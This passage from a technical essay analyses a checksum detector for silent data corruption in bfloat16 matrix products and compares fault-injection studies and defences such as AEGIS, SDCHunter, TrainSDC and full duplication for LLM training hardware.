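For each row i of the product, the detector computes a residual, which is the verification difference divided by a measure of the row's size:

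r_i = |(Ce)_i − (A(Be))_i| / s_i, with s = |A|(|B|e).

The divisor s_i is the row sum with every term replaced by its absolute value, and it is about 4.2 million for these matrices. The program does all the summing in float64, so nearly all of the difference comes from rounding in C. Since s_i depends only on A and B, a fault in C cannot enlarge it and mask the error.

Khosla discarded two earlier versions, one of which divided by the sum of all the elements of C. When C has entries of both signs, that sum is sometimes close to zero, and an ordinary rounding error then gives a very large quotient. The largest quotient on correct products was 389 times the median.

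The next version divided by the sum of all the elements of |A||B|, which cannot cancel because none of them is negative. But it added up the rows before comparing, so one wrong element had to be detected among the rounding errors of 16.8 million stored numbers instead of 4,096. In these matrices, the rounding noise in such a total is around 145, while reversing the sign of a typical element changes the total by only 43. That version missed all 1,800 sign and mantissa flips. Khosla at first blamed the vector of ones, then retracted the claim when a row-by-row comparison caught 155 of 200 sign flips on the same data.

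### From one alarm per million products to a threshold

A product has 4,096 rows, each of which can raise a false alarm. For a rate of one per million products, the rate p for a single row must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 10⁻⁶, so p ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This assumes that the rows are independent. Khosla tested the assumption by counting the rows above the 99th percentile in each product. The variance of the count was 39.9, compared with the 40.6 expected for independent rows. The assumption matters little, because even if the rows are dependent, the chance of an alarm somewhere in the product cannot exceed 4,096 times the chance for one row.

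The harder problem is that 80 million rows are too few to show an event with a probability of 2.44 × 10⁻¹⁰. Khosla therefore used a standard method for estimating rare floods and storms, which fits a curve to the largest observations and extends it. The curve is the Generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a value exceeds a cutoff by more than x, given that it exceeds the cutoff at all, is

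(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail decays. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at a finite value.

The fit above the 99th percentile, 1.39 × 10⁻⁶, gave ξ = −0.078 and an end point of 3.74 × 10⁻⁶. One row in 100 exceeds that percentile, so the threshold must be a value that only 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ of those rows exceed. Solving the formula for it gives

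[1.39 + (3.74 − 1.39) × (1 − (2.44 × 10⁻⁸)^0.078)] × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.14 × 10⁻⁶.

A second fit, above the 99.9th percentile, gave 3.34 × 10⁻⁶. Khosla had decided beforehand to distrust the method if the fits disagreed by more than a factor of two, and the two differed by 6%. A third fit was impossible because the program had saved only the 64 largest residuals of each product.

### Is the rate really one in a million?

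The residuals behave like the absolute values of normally distributed errors, as expected when each is the sum of 4,096 small roundings. Absolute values of normal errors with the same median would have 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of 1.06, 1.39 and 1.78 millionths, which match the measured percentiles to three digits.

A normal distribution has no end point, so a fitted curve that has one underestimates the far tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, fitted the Generalized Pareto distribution to ten million normal values above the 99th percentile and also got a negative shape, −0.088. Their curve followed the true tail well down to about one in 10,000 of those values. Khosla extrapolated to one in 41 million.

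If the residuals are normally distributed even in the far tails, the threshold of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶ would produce about 23 false alarms per million products, and the threshold from the second fit, which is 6% higher, would produce about 2.4. Because such a small change in the threshold changes the rate roughly tenfold, agreement between thresholds to within a factor of two is a very weak test.

One of Khosla's own measurements is also evidence against the stated rate. In a pilot run of 2,000 correct products, the largest residual was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold and therefore a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in 2,000 products is 0.2% at a rate of one per million and about 4.5% at 23 per million. Khosla nevertheless treats the threshold's position between the maxima of two clean runs as reassuring.

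Raising the threshold to 3.42 × 10⁻⁶ would give one alarm per million products under the normal distribution and would reduce the share of sign flips detected by only about two percentage points.

### Which flipped bits the detector sees

To test detection, Khosla flipped one, two or four random bits in the stored output and counted how often any row exceeded the threshold. Each cell covers 200 products. The last column is calculated from the threshold and the bfloat16 format, as explained below.

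| Bits flipped | One flip | Two flips | Four flips | One flip, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 94.5% | 100% | 76% |
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 96.5% | 100% | 85% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 89.5% | 98% | 67% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% | 8.5% | 12% | 3% |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying the threshold by s_i, which is 4.2 million, gives an absolute error of about 13.2 in the row sum. The elements of C are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 21.3. Reversing an element's sign changes the row sum by twice the element, so the detector catches the error only if the element's magnitude exceeds 6.6, which is true of 76% of elements.

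Many exponent flips are hard to catch because they make the number smaller. In bfloat16, the highest exponent bit is 1 for every number of size 2 or more. Flipping it reduces the element to almost zero, so the row sum changes only by about the element's original size. The detector catches this change in elements above 13.2, which make up 54% of the total. It also catches the flip in the 7% of elements smaller than 2, where the result is a huge or invalid number. Overall, it catches about 61% of flips in this bit.

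The detector catches about 30% of errors that flip the lowest exponent bit, which doubles or halves the element. It catches 54% of flips in the next bit up, which change the element by a factor of four, and about 93% of flips in each of the five remaining exponent bits. The average over all eight is 76%, which matches Khosla's measurement (304 of 400). A different calibration could not have reached the 90% target, since any acceptable threshold has to stay above the rounding noise.

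A flip in one of the three lowest mantissa bits changes an element of size 16 to 32 by at most 0.5, and one of size 32 to 64 by at most 1. Four such flips in the same row would still total far less than 13.2. Khosla ran 600 tests with no detections, and confirmed on a sample that the flips had changed the stored values.

The largest residual in these tests was the same to four digits whether one, two or four bits had flipped. Khosla also found the same minimum in every mantissa test and could not explain it. The tests probably agree because they all reuse the same random matrices. With 4,096 rows, rounding alone typically gives the worst row a residual of about 8.5, and a change of less than 1 in another row doesn't affect that maximum. The highest value in the low-mantissa tests also matches the maximum Khosla recorded for correct products of the same size.

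### Why a longer sum hides nothing more

Khosla expected errors to become harder to see as the contraction length k grows, and predicted that the detector would catch over 95% of sign flips at k = 512 and under 70% at k = 8,192. The measurements contradict this. For each length, the threshold here is the largest residual among 500 correct products:

| Contraction length | Median residual on correct products | Sign flips detected |
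|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% |
| 1,024 | 7.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 75% |
| 2,048 | 5.15 × 10⁻⁷ | 73% |
| 4,096 | 3.64 × 10⁻⁷ | 81% |
| 8,192 | 2.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 77% |

With 100 tests per length, differences of a few points are due to chance. The median residual falls as 1/√k because the rounding noise grows as √k while s_i grows as k. An element of C is a sum of k terms with random signs, so its typical size also grows as √k. Flipping its sign therefore causes an error that grows at the same rate as the rounding noise that hides it.

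Nearly all of that noise comes from the final rounding to bfloat16. Adding up the rounding errors expected for 4,096 stored elements gives a standard deviation of 2.26, and calculating the standard deviation from the median that Khosla measured gives the same value.

Each stored element in a row adds its own rounding error to the row sum, but the size of a fault in one element doesn't depend on the row's length. Checking 256 columns at a time instead of 4,096 would therefore cut the rounding noise by a factor of four and raise the detection rate for single sign flips to about 94%.

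### Residuals that are not numbers

Khosla originally counted a fault as detected if the residual was greater than the threshold. With upper exponent flips at k = 1,024, this gave the strange result that the detector caught 91% of cases with two flips but only 85% with four. An audit before publication found that some residuals were not finite and had been counted as passing the check. The error lowered detection rates by up to 14 percentage points in 10 of the 15 groups of tests on upper exponent bits. After the correction, the rates were 96% with two flips and 99% with four.

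The check misses errors that make the residual NaN, because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false. Flipping the top exponent bit of an element between 1 and 2 sets all its exponent bits to 1, which in bfloat16 makes it NaN unless the element was exactly 1. The sum of the row is then NaN as well. Khosla describes the missed residuals as infinite, but under IEEE 754 infinity is greater than any finite threshold and would have raised an alarm.

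Khosla's fix reports a fault whenever the residual exceeds the threshold or is not finite. Programmers can get the same protection by accepting a product only if its residual is less than or equal to the threshold.

### One GPU, and random matrices

All the measurements come from one author and one GPU, a Tesla T4 from 2018. NVIDIA's tuning guide for its later Ampere chips and *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi et al., 2021) both list float16 but not bfloat16 as an input format for matrix units of the T4's generation. According to a PyTorch forum thread, *Bfloat16 on nvidia V100 gpu*, older GPUs emulate bfloat16 by computing in float32. The T4 therefore almost certainly did not use the kind of circuit that multiplies bfloat16 matrices in current LLM training.

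This probably matters little for the noise, because both routes accumulate in float32 and round to bfloat16 at the end. It would matter a lot for real faults, which can affect one circuit and not another, but Khosla injected all the errors in software.

The choice of data is a more serious limit. With entries between 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, s_i stays the same, so the threshold would still be 13.2. But each element of C is about 1,000 instead of 21, so the rounding noise in a row sum is roughly 100, and nearly every correct product would raise an alarm. Even at half that matrix size, Gao and colleagues measured a difference of 56 on an H100 that was working correctly.

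V-ABFT avoids these false alarms because it treats row means separately, but its threshold for such data would be about 35,000. For the original matrices, its threshold is 136, ten times Khosla's. A measured threshold can be much tighter than a calculated one, but, like the tolerances that researchers found by trial around 1990, it suits only data similar to the data used to set it.

The 76% is also not an estimate of how many real faults a checksum would catch, because it gives all eight exponent bits equal weight and assumes that only stored outputs go wrong. The faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues examined returned values near zero, large values with the wrong sign, and infinities. The results for four flips suggest that defects that corrupt many elements at once also give the detector more chances to find an error.

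### Which misses come from rounding

Khosla concludes that a checksum is a low-overhead first filter that misses known kinds of errors, and considers this consistent with Ma and colleagues' test on faulty machines. But the two results have different causes. Khosla's threshold is close to the noise, which comes from rounding to bfloat16. Ma and colleagues' float32 check involved no such rounding, and its threshold was far above the noise.

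If the same errors occurred in the float32 accumulators and the check ran before rounding, V-ABFT's threshold for these matrices would be about 0.017. The check would then catch more than 99% of sign and exponent flips and about 91% of flips in the three lowest mantissa bits. Nearly all the misses in Khosla's tests therefore result from checking after rounding.

Checksums also miss other errors, such as those that cancel within a row or were already present in the inputs. The experiment did not test these cases, because each single flip changed one element of C and left A and B intact. Moving the check to the accumulators also means that it misses errors introduced afterwards, during the conversion to bfloat16 or on the way to memory, which Khosla's detector can catch.

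## What undetected corruption costs, and how checksums compare with other defences

A checksum that misses small errors is good enough if training recovers from them. In 2026, three groups injected faults into training runs to see which errors do damage. Most errors had no visible effect on the trained model, but the groups' results conflict on which computations are most vulnerable.

### Errors a run absorbs, and errors it can't

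Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained small LLaMA-style models on one GPU and injected faults with a tool that modifies instructions as they run. The tool flipped a chosen bit in an input to a matrix-multiply instruction, then restored it, so the fault corrupted only the computation. They trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps, with a fault in about one step in ten. Without faults, the model's loss on held-out text was 4.30 ± 0.006.

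Flips in the sign bit, the mantissa or the three lowest exponent bits made no measurable difference. Flips in the next two exponent bits, which change a number by a factor of at least 256, raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaN.

The final loss also depended on how often the fault occurred. With an upper exponent bit flipped during the backward pass, the loss ended at 7.38 when a fault occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as without faults.

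Some errors do permanent damage through the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average of each squared gradient and divides the update by the square root of that average. If one enormous gradient makes the average infinite, it stays infinite, and the weight never changes again. Most training code prevents this by clipping, which scales the whole gradient down when its norm exceeds a limit. But if the norm overflows to infinity, the scaling factor is zero and the step contributes nothing. In data-parallel training, one faulty GPU could therefore waste a step's work on thousands of others.

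*LLM-PRISM*, from NVIDIA and the University of Rochester, simulated defects in the circuit design of the H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. It then replayed these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value, about as much as clean runs vary. By this measure, faults were harmless when they struck at most 1% of steps, and damage appeared when they struck 5% or more.

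The effect of a fault depended on the number format. For the smaller model, 27% of bfloat16 runs crashed and another 6% finished with a changed perplexity. In FP8, 42% crashed but only 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity. FP8 faults therefore stopped more runs but were much easier to notice.

The two experiments differ on which matrix products are most dangerous to corrupt. In the *LLM-PRISM* runs, faults in the forward and input-gradient products caused crash rates of about 60%, while faults in the weight gradients did little. The team attributes the weight-gradient result to the optimiser, which smooths a wrong gradient over many steps, and to averaging across 16 GPUs, which dilutes it. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the backward pass caused almost all the damage. They used one GPU, so averaging could not dilute the errors, and they did not report input gradients and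 weight gradients separately. Dilution helps only with modest errors, since an error of 10³⁰ is still enormous when divided by 16.

AEGIS, ByteDance's detector, needed extra column checks only for weight-gradient products. If those products tolerate faults as well as the *LLM-PRISM* runs suggest, the extra checks are the easiest to drop.

### Why small gradients are fragile

The later study *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the backward pass's sensitivity to whether the flipped exponent bit was 0 or 1. With exponent bits numbered from 0 at the lowest, flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if it was 1.

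A gradient of 10⁻⁵, for example, has a 0 in bit 4, so flipping that bit multiplies the gradient by 65,536, to 0.66. An activation of 0.33 has a 1 in bit 4, so the same flip shrinks it almost to zero. Losing one value from a sum of thousands does little harm, but adding one that is 65,536 times too large can outweigh the rest. This may also be why Altenbernd and colleagues' forward-pass faults did so little damage.

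The remedy is to multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 2¹⁵ times larger, and to divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. The gradient of 10⁻⁵ is then 0.33 during the backward pass, and the flip shrinks it. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number below 2, so scaling does not protect against a flip of that bit.

Xia and colleagues tested scaling alone on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from random weights with a fault in almost every step. When each fault corrupted ten values, scaling reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07 for Llama and from 5.43 to 0.25 for Qwen. Scaling needs almost no extra compute, but it leaves the faulty GPU in the cluster, and it failed when each fault corrupted 100,000 values.

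### Lasting damage from queries and keys

Xia and colleagues injected faults into the forward pass by flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 values, in 1% of steps, on one GPU of a data-parallel run. They then compared the loss with that of a fault-free run. Faults in the attention values or the feed-forward block caused large jumps in the loss that faded, while faults in the queries and keys caused small jumps but left the loss among the furthest from the fault-free run at the end of training.

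The jumps are small because softmax turns any score, however wrong, into a weight between 0 and 1, so the activations that follow look normal. But the model has attended to the wrong tokens, so the gradients it learns from are wrong too. The pattern held when the team changed the layer, the fault rate and the number of corrupted values.

"Lasting" here means lasting for a few hundred steps, because the runs ended 800 to 950 steps after the faults began. The effects were also judged against the variation between fault-free runs, which differed by less than 0.0005 in final loss, so a fault could change the loss by many times that amount and still do little harm.

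Checksums suit this weak point fairly well, since Q and K come from ordinary matrix products. However, many models normalise Q and K, or rotate them to encode each token's position, before passing them to the attention kernel. A checksum on the products does not cover these steps.

### Real faults and unstable training

In fault-injection experiments, researchers choose how often faults occur. Researchers at Amazon Web Services, some of whom had worked on the 2025 test of faulty machines, instead measured the damage from real faults. They trained a 24-layer model for 5,000 steps on 12 machines known to produce silent data corruption. With conservative settings, the worst machine's final loss was 0.17% above a healthy machine's. With a learning rate ten times higher, the healthy machine reached a lower loss than before, but five faulty machines did clearly worse and training diverged on one.

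Most of the harm occurred early in training. When the team restarted the same high-rate run from a healthy checkpoint taken after the warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises, the worst machine finished only 0.05% behind. Earlier faults also tended to do more damage in the *LLM-PRISM* runs.

Model size also mattered, as one machine computed the default model without error but produced NaNs when the model was 6,144 features wide. Skipping the NaN steps did not save the run, because the gradients had already begun to explode. Capping each gradient value did not prevent the NaNs, and in a separate test the strictest cap raised the healthy machine's loss by 2%.

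### How fine a checksum has to be

These results allow a rough estimate of the errors a checksum must catch to protect the loss. In the 4,096-by-4,096 random matrices used earlier to compare thresholds, each product summed to form an element of C is typically about 0.25. Multiplying one input by 256, the smallest harmful change in Altenbernd and colleagues' test, adds about 64 to an element of C, three times the element's typical size. The proportions are the same if all the numbers are much smaller, as gradients are.

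| Check | Threshold | Catches an error of 64? |
|---|---|---|
| k·u rule, float32 | 1,000 | No |
| V-ABFT, after rounding to bfloat16 | 136 | No |
| Khosla's measured threshold, after rounding | 13 | Yes |
| V-ABFT, before rounding | 0.017 | Yes |

Flipping the next higher exponent bit multiplies the input by 65,536 and adds about 16,000, which every check in the table catches. A well-calibrated check of the stored outputs is therefore nearly enough to stop the loss from rising, and a check before rounding is thousands of times finer than that purpose requires.

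The finer check is still worth having because real faults recur. A tiny error matters mainly as evidence of a defective GPU, which may do worse on the next workload, as Node 6 did in the 2025 test. But in Amazon's NaN case, no check would have found anything on the machine until the model grew.

### Testing hardware offline

The oldest defence is to take GPUs out of service and run diagnostic programs on them. Meta (2025) estimates about one silent fault per thousand devices and recommends frequent testing throughout a device's life, because some defects appear only after months of use. At ByteDance, AEGIS similarly found 13 faulty GPUs in the equivalent of nearly five months on 10,000 GPUs.

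Offline tests are slow and miss many of these devices. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues put the time to identify one faulty GPU at over eight hours. Running an eight-hour test once on every device in a cluster of 10,000 would use 80,000 GPU-hours.

### Replaying the job

Engineers can also repeat the training steps that went wrong and check whether the results differ. Zheng and colleagues describe starting ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in at least six, at different steps, and the rest ran normally. In another case, a wrong token count crashed correct code several operations later. Engineers often spent days or weeks searching for a software bug before they suspected the hardware.

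Replay becomes expensive when the fault is rare. Across ByteDance's faulty GPUs, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from all of them to one in a hundred million. Zheng and colleagues estimated the compute needed to diagnose a fault by software replay alone, as a share of a complete training run:

| Share of replays that expose the fault | Diagnosis | Retraining from a clean checkpoint |
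|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.029% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 290% | 1.5% |

For rare faults, finding the faulty GPU takes far more GPU time than repeating the spoiled work. ByteDance's replay system, SDCHunter, reduces that time by searching in two stages. It first splits the cluster into groups that process the same batch and compares hashes of the data passing between them, which slows the replay by about 3%. When the hashes from two groups differ, it repeats the step on the suspect group and a healthy one and hashes the intermediate results. Hashing the output of every GPU kernel across the whole cluster would have slowed training by 684%.

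SDCHunter has resolved 40 incidents and cut diagnosis from days to under an hour. It requires fully deterministic training, but it covers every operation, including the many that have no checksum. However, it starts only after somebody notices a problem, and 15 of the 18 incidents in the AEGIS deployment caused no visible failure.

### Watching the training metrics

Automatic detection can be faster than relying on engineers to notice problems. When Google's system for *Gemini 2.5* repeats a suspicious step, it also compares checksums of intermediate results from each device to find the faulty one. These checksums are fingerprints for comparing two runs, not row or column sums. On earlier runs, Google needed many hours to find a faulty machine and then had to discard a large number of steps. The new system took a few minutes to find one. Repeating 0.25% of steps adds little direct overhead.

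Altenbernd and colleagues built a similar detector from the optimiser's own statistics. It tracks R, the typical size of the weight changes in whichever group of weights is changing most. A step is suspicious if

|change in R| > μ / (α·√ΔG),

where μ is the average change in R during warm-up, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α is a sensitivity setting, here 0.05. If the norm rises by 100, a change in R of twice the average triggers a repeat of the step. If it rises by 1, the change must be 20 times the average. If the norm falls or stays level, no finite change in R is large enough, so the detector can't see a fault that leaves the norm alone. An infinite or NaN norm always triggers a repeat.

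The team tested the detector on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, training each for 10,000 steps and injecting a fault about every 100 steps. The faults raised the final loss by 0.08 to 0.12, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to the fault-free value in all three models. The detector slowed training by about 1% or less and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs. The injected faults were large exponent flips in the two most sensitive computations, and the team switched the fault off during each repeat, whereas a defective GPU may fail again when the step is repeated.

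Xia and colleagues got much worse results from the same method. It slowed their training by 11% to 12%, and with ten corrupted values per fault it removed only about 40% of the rise in perplexity. Their implementation may have been slower, but they also tested different faults, flipping random bits throughout the model instead of selected bits in two kernels.

Small errors are generally hard to catch by monitoring the loss. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's tensors by up to 10%, the loss at first moved by less than 5%. On GPUs with real faults, wrong tensor values appeared well before the loss changed.

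### Computing twice

Xia and colleagues' system, TrainSDC, duplicates computation only for the queries and keys, where monitoring works worst in the forward pass. It also repeats their normalisation and position steps, then compares fingerprints of the two results. One of the fingerprints depends on each value's position, so it can detect two swapped values, which AEGIS's XOR fingerprint cannot.

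TrainSDC checks the rest of the forward pass by comparing how much the activations in each monitored block grow on different GPUs, and it relies on gradient scaling for the backward pass. The complete system slowed training by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen. It kept the rise in perplexity below 0.2 even with 100,000 corrupted values per fault, a level at which unprotected training diverged.

The monitoring part detects fewer faults than this result suggests. It detected 35% of the faults in Llama and 15% of those in Qwen when ten values were corrupted, and 85% and 67% when 100,000 were corrupted. So most of the protection against small faults comes from scaling, which does not detect faults. Under the same faults, *ATTNChecker*, the checksum system for extreme values in attention, slowed Llama by 7.65% and Qwen by 36.7% and barely reduced the damage from small faults.

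*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, duplicates all the arithmetic. Where it can, it uses the recomputation of activations in the backward pass as the second copy, and it moves most of the remaining duplicates into the time that GPUs spend waiting for data. On up to 32 H200 GPUs, with models including Llama-3-70B, it slowed training by 3% to 14%. Its throughput was 12% to 35% higher than that of plain duplication.

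Full duplication covers normalisation, softmax and the other operations that checksums cannot, but like AEGIS's replay, it can miss an error that repeats exactly. Park and colleagues rejected checksums as impractical at the precision of LLM training. Their objection is fair for checksums of bfloat16 outputs, but AEGIS avoids the problem by summing the float32 accumulators.

### What detection may cost on 10,000 GPUs

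The AEGIS deployment had one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Its 0.86% slowdown uses about 16,700 GPU-hours between incidents, equivalent to 1.7 hours of the whole cluster. AEGIS saves compute overall if an undetected incident would waste more than that.

Lost training progress alone might not reach that figure. Altenbernd and colleagues estimate that each injected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps, or 15 to 20 minutes at an assumed 30 seconds per step. This estimate may be too high for an isolated fault, because they averaged it over about 100 faults per run, and a single fault lasting one step had no measurable effect in their other tests.

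The stronger case for detection is the time lost when a fault recurs and nobody knows why. For the three incidents with visible failures to justify all of AEGIS's overhead on their own, each would have to waste at least ten hours of cluster time. Google's "many hours" and ByteDance's days of debugging make that plausible, especially if the cluster is idle during the search.

The calculation divides the whole 0.86% slowdown among all 18 detections, although that figure covers fingerprints as well as checksums. In the worst case for checksums, where they caused the entire slowdown, each of the six incidents they found (counting outlier warnings) took five hours of cluster time. The calculation also assumes a constant fault rate, but 13 incidents fell in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, so the cluster time used per incident rose from 1.2 hours to 3.0. An operator could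 check fewer products as faults become rarer, but GPUs that wear out later would then go undetected for longer.

The same arithmetic gives a price for the other defences, at one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours:

| Defence | What it covers | What it needs | Slowdown | Cluster-hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating suspicious steps, as Google does | Any fault that disturbs the metrics | Deterministic training | 0.25% | 0.5 |
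| AEGIS, sampled | Matrix products, attention, recomputed operations | Deterministic kernels, access to accumulators | 0.86% | 1.7 |
| Monitoring weight updates | Faults that cause unusual updates | Optimiser statistics | about 1% | 1.9 |
| TrainSDC | Queries and keys directly, the rest partly | Several data-parallel GPUs | 1.65–6.76% | 3.2–13 |
| AEGIS, every product | As above, without gaps from sampling | As above | 2.35% | 4.6 |
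| Full duplication | Every operation | Recomputation and idle time | 3–14% | 5.8–27 |

The slowdowns come from different models and clusters, so small differences between rows mean little. The last column also assumes that every method finds the same incidents, which favours methods with small slowdowns. If AEGIS missed two incidents for every one it found because of sampling, and full duplication caught all three with a 3% slowdown, the overhead per incident found would be nearly the same, at 1.7 hours for AEGIS and 1.9 hours for duplication.
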